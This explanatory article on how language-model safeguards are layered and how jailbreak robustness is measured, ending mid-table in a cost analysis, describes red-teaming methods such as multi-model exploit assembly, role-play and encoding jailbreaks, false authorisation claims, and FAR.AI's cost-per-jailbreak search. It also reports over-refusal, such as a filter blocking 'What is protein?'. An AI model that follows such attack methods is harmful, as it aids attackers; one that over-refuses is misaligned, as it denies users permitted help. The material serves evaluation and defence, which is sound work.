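# How strongly language models refuse harmful requests, and whether attackers choose the ones that refuse least

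## Refusals, safeguards and the ways they can fail

A language model refuses when it declines to do what a request asks. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large bodies of text, and what they learn can help a person draft a cover letter, but also write malicious software or run a fraud. Developers therefore train their models to refuse certain requests, and they add filters, monitoring and account bans. All of these measures are safeguards. Security specialists use "threat actor" for a person or group that carries out or prepares attacks, fraud or other serious harm. Refusals are an obstacle for threat actors, and a much greater one with some models than with others.

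### One request on its way through a hosted model

A user might ask a hosted model for help with ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, where the provider can filter and monitor its use.

An input filter checks the request first. This is usually a classifier, a smaller automated system that sorts text into allowed and disallowed kinds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a two-stage filter against cyberattacks. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. If it flags something as related to hacking, a separate language model combines the probe's result with its own to determine whether to block the conversation.

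When a safeguard blocks a request, the user may get an answer from a model less useful to an attacker instead of a refusal. On most interfaces, cyber requests blocked on Fable 5.1 go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set up the biology filter on the earlier Fable 5 the same way, with Opus 5 as the substitute.

If the filter lets the ransomware request through, the model may still refuse it because of its training. During training, people or other AI systems rate sample responses, and the developer adjusts the model towards the responses they prefer, including refusals of harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes this training as the first line of defence but not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse, which is why separate classifiers on requests and responses have become standard for the most advanced models. When a classifier detects a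 likely request for spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the model's reply, instead of blocking the request or letting the model answer as usual, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025).

An output filter then checks the model's answer, and can catch a harmful one even when the question looked innocent. Neither filter changes the model itself, so a model that seems to its users to refuse harmful requests may readily comply with them once the filters are removed.

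The last layer of safeguards is slower and applies to the account. Some misuse shows only across many conversations, so Anthropic summarizes individual exchanges and searches the summaries for patterns. At OpenAI, automated systems flag accounts and trained staff review them in context. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company can extend a ban to the same person's other accounts, and it tries to detect and stop new ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes a stricter refusal threshold in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, for users flagged as high risk, so the model may respond differently to the same request from two users.

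Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the preceding six months, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). These totals include people banned for breaking other terms, such as the company's rules on which regions it serves, so they are not counts of threat actors. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans.

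Providers layer safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. This needs testing, because *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) found that different safeguards on two older models tended to fail on the same harmful requests.

### Three routes to a model

Most people use a model through the provider's own chat app. Companies more often use a developer interface (an API), through which their software sends text to the model and receives its answers. The third route is to download a copy, which is possible only for open-weight models. Anyone can download the parameters of these models (the numbers that make up the trained network), run them privately and alter them. The layers differ by route roughly as follows.

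| Layer | Chat app | Developer's interface | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Provider runs them | Provider runs some; others are optional | None, unless the person running the copy adds them |
| Trained refusal | Present, usually with the provider's standing instructions | Present, often without those instructions | Present until someone alters the model |
| Account monitoring and bans | Provider watches each user | Provider watches the developer's account; the developer must watch its own users | None |

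The system prompt, the standing instructions in the second row, can greatly affect how often a model gives harmful help. Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages, with the production filters switched off. Through the developer's interface with no system prompt, 94.67% of responses gave no harmful help, compared with 99.53% with the claude.ai chat app's system prompt. The share of harmful responses fell from about 5.3% to 0.5% with no change to the model's weights.

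A developer who builds on the interface may write a careful system prompt or none at all. Anthropic offers these developers additional real-time filters on request and advises them to set up human review, which they have to staff. Safeguards also depend on the host. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a filter for suspected child abuse material that scans the images in requests to Claude but not the model's outputs. A report that "Claude refused" or "Claude complied" is therefore incomplete without a description of how the model was accessed.

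Once a model's weights are released, the developer cannot control downloaded copies. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that access rules cannot apply to weights everyone already has, and that no outside filter can constrain the model's inputs or outputs. The only safeguard left is the model's trained refusal, which anyone with a copy can train away.

### Willingness, robustness and removal

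People often speak of a model as "safe" or "permissive" as if this were one quantity. At least three properties hide behind the words.

Willingness is how often a model helps with a harmful request that a user makes directly, without trying to get around the safeguards. Measuring it takes a list of harmful requests and a judge, the person or program that decides whether each response counts as harmful help. The result depends a good deal on the judge, because a strict judge will count more of the same responses as harmful than a lenient one. Anthropic's grading of Fable 5.1 was deliberately strict. In one test the model declined to name an injection dose but then explained how to inject more safely. The grading flagged many answers like this, even ones that discouraged drug use, because they contained procedural detail.

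Refusal robustness is how well a model's refusals hold up when a user tries to get around them. A jailbreak is any prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak is a reusable one that works on most harmful requests in a subject area. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge counts as getting harmful help. Some instead report the share refused. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%.

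Someone who has a model's weights can also remove its safeguards altogether, usually by fine-tuning, a short round of extra training. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes the effort needed as modest. The default version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b follows the company's safety policies, but for the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI also fine-tuned versions as an attacker might, to find out how capable an altered copy could become in biology, chemistry and hacking.

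Two invented open-weight models, Alder and Birch, illustrate how the model that does better on one of these properties can do worse on another. A tester puts 100 harmful requests plainly to each model. Alder helps with 2 and Birch with 10, so Alder looks safer. The tester then spends an hour on each request, rephrasing and arguing. Now Alder helps with 60 and Birch with 25, so Birch looks safer. When a programmer downloads both models and tries to remove their refusals, Alder does better again, because the work takes a week for Alder and an afternoon for Birch.

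Alder is safer with a casual user who gives up at the first refusal, and Birch is safer with one who keeps trying. A programmer with suitable hardware can remove the refusals from either model, in an afternoon for Birch and a few days longer for Alder. If Birch's developer had kept the weights private, outsiders could not do this to Birch, and its robustness would matter much more.

There are signs of the same kind of reversal in real test results. In Anthropic's tests on suicide and self-harm, run on five configurations of its models without a system prompt, Claude Mythos 5 had the highest share of harmless responses to single risky messages, 99.67%. It also had the lowest share of longer conversations that stayed appropriate throughout, 54%, compared with 69% for Opus 5. The margins of error are wide (14 points either way for Mythos 5), so the order could be due to chance. Reviewers of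 the newer Mythos 5.1 did find that over a long conversation the model sometimes became less strict about a limit it had already set, which tests using single messages cannot detect.

### When the same words may come from a defender or an attacker

Many harmful requests are harder to recognise than those discussed so far. A request is dual-use when the same help serves both legitimate and harmful ends, and such requests are common in computer security. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer may ask this in order to repair the flaws, but an attacker who has copied a company's code could make the same request, and the same answer would help them break in.

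Anthropic sorts cyber requests for Fable 5 into four bands. Ransomware is prohibited because it helps attackers far more than defenders. The next band is high-risk dual-use work, such as penetration testing, in which a client hires specialists to break into its own systems. Scanning publicly accessible systems is low-risk dual-use work, and patching known flaws is benign. Whether a penetration test is legitimate or a crime depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, and neither fact is in the text of the request.

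A user can claim authorisation by typing "I have permission to test this network", but the model has no way to check. An attacker can type the same sentence or paste in a forged letter. Accepting such claims lets anyone get around a refusal by lying, but rejecting them turns away honest professionals. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, a model of the same family.

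Providers sometimes look for clues to intent in the material itself. Fable 5.1's filters allow a search for flaws in source code but block the same search in compiled programs, because attackers often lack the source code and defenders usually have it. This rule of thumb also blocks some people who have innocent reasons for searching compiled programs.

The other remedy is to check identity outside the conversation. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which gained three access tiers in October 2026, individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Firms that want help with offensive testing must supply proof such as an accreditation or a redacted test report, preferably through a link that Anthropic can check. Verified users then face fewer blocks. OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Daybreak, but says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect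 such checks to prevent all misuse.

Over-refusal is the refusal of a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. Filters can also block harmless questions. Anthropic deliberately sets a "safety margin" around dangerous requests and blocks many requests within it that it would rather allow. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that when Fable 5 came out in June 2026, the question "What is protein?" was passed down to a weaker model. The margin can shrink as filters improve. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic rates the two models' safeguards as equally robust.

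Attackers can also exploit dual use by combining models. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to obtain working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a known flaw. It never got one from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak. In ten sessions, however, the testers obtained pieces that were each permissible on their own, and in four of those sessions a second, less capable model helped turn the pieces into a working exploit. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as much without Fable 5.1, so the test is weak evidence that Fable 5.1 added anything. It does show that an attacker can continue after one model refuses. The attacker can try a jailbreak, combine models, or turn to switching (moving to another model after a refusal).

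Attackers gain more by switching models if, when tested on the same requests under the same conditions, the models differ widely in how often they comply and how hard their safeguards are to bypass. Attackers may look for the model that refuses least, or they may choose the most capable model, the cheapest, or one they already have an account with, and deal with refusals as they come up.

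## When two attack success rates can be compared

Two attack success rates can differ because of how they were measured, even if the models are equally easy to misuse. Suppose one laboratory reports that jailbreaks succeed on 65% of harmful requests to one model, and another reports 40% for a second model. The laboratories may have allowed different numbers of attempts, sent different requests or counted different answers as harmful, and any of these differences alone could produce the gap. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions under which such figures support a conclusion about the models themselves.

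They start with an example from clinical trials. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive for two years and 40% of patients on an old one survive for three, those figures don't show that the new drug is better. Doctors would dismiss that comparison at once, but jailbreak researchers often publish comparisons with the same flaw.

### What the rate estimates

A tester tries each goal on a list, such as "write a phishing email", one or more times, and a judge marks the answers. For n goals, with a fixed limit on the attempts at each:

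attack success rate = (number of goals with at least one answer marked harmful) ÷ n

An attack success rate is usually the share of goals achieved rather than of attempts that succeed, so a goal achieved only on the fiftieth attempt counts as much as one achieved on the first.

The goals on the list are a sample of the kind of harmful requests the tester wants to know about, so the measured rate estimates the probability that an attack succeeds on a goal drawn from the whole population of such requests. To define this probability precisely, Chouldechova and colleagues specify a threat model with three parts.

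- The success criteria state which answers count as harmful. In theory an "oracle" applies them without error. In practice a fallible judge stands in for it.
- The goal distribution is the population of harmful requests that the list should represent.
- The attack conditions cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints, including whether the attacker developed the jailbreak on the model under test or on another one.

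The tester also needs a rule for combining attempts, such as counting a goal as achieved if any of 50 attempts works.

Two attack success rates can be compared if they meet two requirements. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two population quantities are worth comparing, which a two-year and a three-year survival rate are not. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate is a sound estimate of its own quantity. A larger sample reduces random error but doesn't fix an incoherent comparison or a biased judge.

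Giving two models the same test does not guarantee a fair comparison. If one developer trained its model on the test questions, the test measures different things in the two models. A fair comparison can also use different prompts. For example, a study of toxic speech in Canada needs different prompts in English and French, but it should define toxic speech the same way in both languages.

### Repeated attempts

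Chouldechova and colleagues examine an earlier study in which one attack scored 89% and a rival 31% on the same version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2. These scores do not show which attack is better, because the earlier researchers drew 392 answers per request for the first attack and one for the second. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time.

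The same problem arises between models. Two hypothetical models, Cedar and Elm, each have a 2% attack success rate when a tester tries every prompt once. Every prompt has a 2% chance of working on each attempt against Cedar, while 2% of the prompts always work against Elm and the rest never do. The chance that a Cedar prompt fails 50 times in a row is 0.98^50, or about 36%.

| | One attempt per prompt | 50 attempts per prompt |
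|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 2% | 64% |
| Elm | 2% | 2% |

A single-attempt score cannot tell the two apart, though a persistent user will get far more from Cedar.

Real models fall in between. Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, took about 65 requests that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had each refused, among them requests for ransom notes and malware, and made 25 slightly reworded variants of each. GPT-4o refused 95.6% of the variants and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7%. Yet 27.7% of the original requests to GPT-4o, and 31.8% of those to GPT-4.1, had at least one variant that got the model to produce some or all of the forbidden content. If GPT-4o's failures had been spread evenly, as Cedar's are, 25 variants would have broken about 67% of the requests. The failures were concentrated in particular requests, which puts both models nearer to Elm.

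What the user asked for mattered more than how they phrased it. GPT-4.1 complied with 24% of the variants asking for ransomware text and none of those asking for malware code. A test set with more requests for ransomware text would therefore give the same model a higher attack success rate.

Sampling settings can also move a model between the two patterns. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 under 49 sampling settings, drawing 49 answers per request under each, and then added two higher temperatures. On the 13-billion-parameter chat version, about 20% of single answers counted as harmful under nearly every setting, but the share of requests with at least one harmful answer in 49 rose steadily with temperature. At higher temperatures, many of the easy requests succeeded less often, while more of the nearly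 impossible ones gained a small chance of success, which 49 attempts can make a likely one. On the 7-billion-parameter version, the single-attempt rate also rose more clearly with temperature.

The researchers then sent the 7-billion-parameter version 160 plain requests, 50 times each, at a very high temperature. Without any jailbreak, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, the best had scored 88% on this model with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the success credited to jailbreaks came from repeated attempts.

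*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how the attack success rate rises with repeated attempts. It assumes that each request has its own fixed chance of success and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests on which every attempt has failed then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where N is the number of attempts and α is small if many requests have almost no chance of success. With α at 0.4, going from 100 attempts to 1,000 cuts that share to about 40% of what it was, so if half the requests had failed every time after 100 attempts, about a fifth would have after 1,000. Using 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points,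 compared with 12.04 for a simpler estimate. In the paper's tests on GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth.

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, avoid sampling thousands of answers by using the model's word probabilities, which are available when the weights are public. They follow the most likely openings of a reply and add up the probability of those that an automated judge labels harmful. Four small open-weight models tied on the usual test, giving no harmful answers to 100 plain requests when they always chose the most likely next word. But the probability of harm measured this way was 0.002 for Llama 3.1 and 0.211 for Mistral 7B, about a hundred times higher.

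The usual test also failed to separate models at the other extreme. When the researchers tried 18 jailbreak templates and counted a success if any of them worked, three of the four models had a 100% attack success rate. The probability measure still separated them, and Mistral, the worst of the four on plain requests, now did better than the two Qwen models. The measure covers only the start of a reply, but it correlated moderately with actual results (rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73).

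Testers should make several attempts and check that they differ. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that testing each prompt once misclassified 7.6% of prompts, and recommends at least three samples. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test whose hundred attempts were nearly identical, because the prompt never changed and the model ran with its randomness switched off.

An attacker can also vary the attack's settings. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran 36 versions of one cipher-based attack on Mistral 7B. The best version succeeded on 81% of the prompts and the average version on 16%, but every prompt had at least one version that succeeded on it. A tester could therefore report the model's attack success rate as 16%, 81% or 100%.

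### When the judge makes mistakes

A judge can miss harmful answers and can flag harmless ones. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers it catches, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags. If α now stands for the true attack success rate with one attempt per goal, the rate a tester should expect to measure is

expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

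Suppose two models each give harmful help on 10% of requests, and a judge catches 90% of the harmful answers from either. The judge also mislabels 2% of the first model's harmless answers as harmful. For the second model, which often discusses a dangerous topic at length before declining, it mislabels 12%.

| | True rate | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers flagged | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
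| First model | 10% | 0.90 × 10% = 9% | 0.02 × 90% = 1.8% | 10.8% |
| Second model | 10% | 0.90 × 10% = 9% | 0.12 × 90% = 10.8% | 19.8% |

The second model appears almost twice as permissive as the first, though the two are equally permissive. A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct the measured rate by subtracting the FPR and dividing the result by TPR − FPR. Here, (19.8 − 12) ÷ (90 − 12) gives the true rate of 10%. This requires people to check a sample of answers from each model, because a judge's average accuracy over all models hides how its error rates differ between them.

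Repeated attempts increase the effect of false positives on the attack success rate. Suppose a model never gives harmful help, but the judge wrongly flags 2% of its answers at random. After 50 attempts at each request, the judge will have flagged at least one answer for 64% of the requests, by the same arithmetic as for Cedar.

Judges make errors large enough to change which model looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues point to a study in which a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a judge built on ChatGPT, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reversed the ranking.

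*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared three judges on eight attacks. The simplest judge counts an answer as harmful if it contains no stock phrase of refusal. Attacks that translate a request into a less common language succeeded 96.0% of the time according to this judge, but 2.7% of the time according to a language model that scored refusal, specificity and convincingness. The researchers read 50 final answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

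The choice of judge also changed the comparison between models. Under an attack that rewrites the request, the phrase-matching judge scored Vicuna-7B at 98% and Qwen3-8B at 100%, while the language-model judge scored them at 64% and 4%. An attacker who relied on the phrase-matching scores would think the two models were about equally easy to attack.

More sophisticated judges also make mistakes. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found that a classifier trained for the task caught 97% of harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. When three general chat models were used as judges, 81% to 94% of the answers they flagged were harmful, but they caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. Adding one sentence of refusal to the start of a harmful answer often made them label it harmless. A model that often opens with a disclaimer could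 therefore score as safer than it is.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives the most negative assessment of automated judges, which it compared with 6,642 human labels on answers from four open-weight models. On a sample split evenly between harmful and harmless answers, many judges did little better than guessing. One widely used judge was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1's answers to plain requests and 58% of the time on a larger Gemma model's. An attack that makes a large number of slightly altered attempts looked strongest in one comparison but was the weakest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

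These accuracy figures come from a hard sample, because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged. This left out the plain refusals that any judge would recognise, so accuracy across all answers would be higher. But an attack success rate is a count of flagged answers, so errors on those answers directly affect it. Adding more judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all the judges gave the same wrong verdict.

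Even a perfect judge of compliance may not measure what an attacker wants. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even when the malicious code would not run. Under this rule, a weak model that writes broken malware scores the same as a strong model that writes working malware. Scoring how specific and convincing the answers are only partly helps, because wrong instructions can be both. To learn which model is more useful to an attacker, a tester has to check whether the answers work.

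### Conversations, system prompts and reasoning

Most standard tests judge a model's reply to a single message, not how well it resists attacks over a conversation. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models both ways for Cisco. They sent each model 2,006 single messages and ran 6,986 conversational attacks in total across the 15 models. The table lists nine of the models, ordered by single-message result.

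| Model | Attack success rate, single message | Attack success rate, conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

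Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest attack success rate of the 15 models on single messages and the lowest in conversations. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 had almost the same rate on single messages, but GPT-5.4's was more than twice as high in conversations. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose from 18% on single messages to 73% in conversations.

The two columns differ in their attacks as well as in their length, so we can't conclude from them that conversation makes the Nova models safer. Cisco's team chose its prompts partly because they had a high success rate, while the conversations follow strategies such as role-play and gradual escalation. Comparisons down a column are fairer than comparisons across a row. Small gaps in the conversation column still mean little, because the 6,986 attacks come from only 1,456 conversations, fewer than 100 per model, and attacks within one conversation are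 not independent. The researchers also did not recheck the success labels.

The two Grok rows differ only in whether the model was set to reason through a problem before answering. Attacks in conversations succeeded 43% of the time with reasoning on and 88% of the time with it off. This is one model in one test, and reasoning may not help other models as much. But a figure for "Grok 4.1 Fast" reported without the setting could be off by a factor of two.

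Cisco tested the models without system prompts or content filters, so its figures don't describe a finished chat app or a company's customer-service bot. A developer's system prompt can make a model much safer, as the claude.ai prompt did for Fable 5.1, but even system prompts unrelated to safety can change how reliably a model refuses.

In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave seven small open-weight models system prompts describing personalities, such as conscientious or extraverted, and left the jailbreaks unchanged. On Llama 2 7B, one jailbreak succeeded on 2% of requests with no system prompt and on 58% with the conscientious personality. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate of a different jailbreak fell from 54% to as low as 2%. Everyday roles had similar effects. On Llama 2 13B, a "philosophy tutor" prompt raised the success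 rate by 50 points from a starting rate of 14%, and a "performance engineer" prompt lowered it by 10.

No personality was reliably safe or unsafe, since the same one could raise the attack success rate under one jailbreak and barely affect it under another. Requests with no jailbreak failed every time under all the personalities, so the prompts changed the models' refusal robustness but not their willingness. With no system prompt, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B looked about equally weak, at 88% and 90%. Across the five personalities, the rate ranged from 72% to 84% for Llama 3 8B and from 38% to 86% for Llama 3.1 8B. Each figure is based on 50 requests and the models are old, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to current hosted models, but it would be risky to assume that the effect has disappeared.

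### Tests that favour one model

People usually develop a jailbreak by trial and error on a particular model. If a tester then tries it on a second model, the first will tend to look weaker because the attack was made to fit it. If the jailbreak is well known and only one developer has trained its model to resist it, that model will tend to look stronger. A tester can adapt the attack to each model with equal effort, or develop it on a third model and try it on both. The first design measures how well the models resist an attacker who tailors the attack to each of them, and the second how well they resist one who reuses an existing attack.

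Reporting only the best of many attack templates can inflate the success rate, even when all of them are tested on the same model. The best template scores highest partly because it happens to suit the list of requests used in the test. Testing it again on new requests gives a more accurate estimate.

A related problem is that developers can train on a public benchmark, deliberately or because its text ended up in their data. The model may then refuse the benchmark's requests as written but not the same requests in other words. Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, rewrote requests from a widely used benchmark as literary, theological or bureaucratic puzzles with the same harmful goals. Across 31 models, the attack success rate was 3.84% on the original wording and about 55% on the rewritten versions. The gap was 14 percentage points for Anthropic's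 models and 72.5 for Moonshot AI's.

This result fits the idea that models have learned to recognise familiar wording, but it does not prove that any developer trained on the benchmark. The rewriting also hides the harmful goal, which would make refusal harder even for a model that had never seen the original. Three language models decided most verdicts by majority vote. Those verdicts could be wrong if the models share mistakes of the kind that *A Coin Flip for Safety* found. Still, a low score on well-known public prompts is weak evidence that a model will refuse the same request in unfamiliar words.

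Some "harmful" requests on test lists are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 requests that included a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence. Of ten requests in the set's political activities category, they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, arguably in seven and clearly not in two. A model that answers a harmless request is being helpful, and counting its answer as a failure mistakes a lack of over-refusal for harmful help. The list also cannot show that a model is weaker on politics than on crime, because nobody has made the two sets of requests equally difficult.

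Finally, a hosted model can change between tests while keeping the same name. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out hosted models partly because providers update or withdraw them without notice, and partly because sending harmful requests often led to account suspensions. A suspension can also distort a test's results if it comes before the tester has sent the hardest requests.

### A checklist for reading a comparison

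- Did both models get the same harmful requests, and would a full answer to each really do harm?
- How many attempts did each request get, and did one success count? A rate for one attempt and a rate for many are more informative than either alone.
- On which model did the testers develop the attack? If they tried several versions, Maple and colleagues recommend reporting the best, the average and the share of requests that any version broke.
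- Who or what judged the answers, and how often was the judge wrong on each model, according to people who checked a sample?
- Which version of each model did the testers use, on what date and by what route, and with what system prompt, filters and reasoning setting?
- Did anyone check that the harmful answers would work?
- Is the gap larger than the margin of error? With 50 requests, each request is worth two percentage points.

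## Measuring robustness by the time and money an attack takes

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol look equally safe when a user plainly asks for help with weapons or hacking. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at the research nonprofit FAR.AI put 360 such requests to each model, ten times apiece, and each model gave harmful help on just one. They then looked for universal jailbreaks and found one for every $278 they spent on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with their method would cost more than $14,000, if one exists.

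An attack success rate is measured over a fixed number of tries, but an attacker can usually pay for more. Robustness can instead be measured by the time and money an attacker must spend to get reliable help. This can distinguish between models whose attack success rates are all near zero or all near 100%.

Reliable help from a model matters most to attackers in long tasks. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (July 2026) explains that serious cyberattacks take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model. An attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each exchange needs far more time and money than one who can reuse the same jailbreak.

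### How FAR.AI searched

Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, including role-play, text encodings and false claims of authority. They adapted most from published papers, code repositories and online forums. A candidate jailbreak combines several techniques, and more than 100 million combinations are possible. The team tried 1,500. A program drew 1,000 at random, and a red-teamer (a specialist who attacks systems to test them) built the other 500 from techniques that tend to work.

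The requests covered five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Running every candidate on all of them would have cost too much, so the team tested in three rounds. A candidate first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. A candidate that passed the last round counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. The launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the total at several hundred thousand prompts.

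The team reached all the models through their developer interfaces, with the providers' filters running. It tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of June 29, 2026, and the other three in the week of July 13.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests answered at least once in ten tries, out of 360 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
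| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert candidates | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one at random | $58 | $278 | None found | None found |

The $58 figure for Grok 4.5 counts any jailbreak that was universal in at least one domain. The launch post overstates the result by describing $58 as the cost of an attack that works in every domain, since no jailbreak was universal in biology on any of the four models. In cyber alone, the average cost for Grok 4.5 was $24.

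The expert red-teamer's candidates were universal jailbreaks far more often than random ones. On Grok 4.5, about one in 16 random candidates was a universal jailbreak, compared with more than three in four of the red-teamer's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share was about one in 56 for random candidates and nearly half for the red-teamer's. The red-teamer's attacks did best in the same domains as the random ones, so the red-teamer was mostly exploiting weaknesses that a random search would also have found.

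An automated judge marked the answers, and team members checked 600 of its verdicts. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones, including a third of those in biology. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, too low to count as universal. This makes the zeros in biology less certain, although the judge did pass ten expert-built biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3, and filters on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked most plain biology requests. The judge's miss rate on Claude and GPT models is unknown, because the 200 answers that people checked from earlier versions included no harmful ones.

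### From candidates to dollars

The simplest estimate of an attack's cost divides the cost of testing a candidate by the chance that it works. If a test costs $5 and one candidate in 50 works, an attacker should expect to spend $5 ÷ 0.02 = $250.

FAR.AI calculates its headline figures by dividing total spending by the number of universal jailbreaks found. It found 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro at $278 each, which implies that it spent about $5,000 on the model's 1,000 random candidates, or $5 per candidate. The same calculation for Grok 4.5 gives about $3.65 per candidate. Most of the difference in cost per jailbreak between the two models therefore comes from how often candidates worked, and only a little from the cost of testing them.

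When every candidate fails, the tester can't calculate an average cost per jailbreak but can still set a lower limit on the expected cost. Suppose a tester tries 3,000 candidates at $5 each and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 failures would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, so the expected cost of a jailbreak is at least $5 ÷ 0.001 = $5,000, a third of the $15,000 already spent. In general, if all n tries fail, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3 ÷ n.

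Timm and colleagues applied this rule to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and got a lower limit of about $14,200. They report the same limit for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, although each candidate cost more to test on Gemini than on Grok. The limit depends on how far the search went, so it cannot show which of the two strongest models is harder to break. Finding no successes in 1,000 random candidates puts the success rate below about 0.3%, so there could still be as many as 300,000 jailbreaks among 100 million combinations.

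The headline average has another weakness. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and can save money by dropping bad candidates early. The technical report therefore gives a fuller estimate:

expected cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V ÷ W) × R

- c is the average price of one request.
- The part in square brackets is the average number of requests spent on each candidate. The attacker tries every candidate on 8 requests, and spends another 95 only on the share s that works on at least half of them. A test of 103 requests is long enough to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time.
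- V is the number of candidates and W is the number expected to pass both tests, so V ÷ W is how many the attacker goes through for each success.
- R is 1 when the successful jailbreaks are all different, and higher when they are near-copies. Ten versions of one trick are harder to come across by chance than ten separate tricks.

If each request costs 5 cents, 10% of candidates pass the first check, one in 50 passes both, and R is 2, then each candidate uses 17.5 requests on average and the expected cost is $0.05 × 17.5 × 50 × 2 = $87.50. An attacker who skipped the first check and ran all 103 requests on every candidate would spend $515.

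FAR.AI's own results from the full formula were as follows.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
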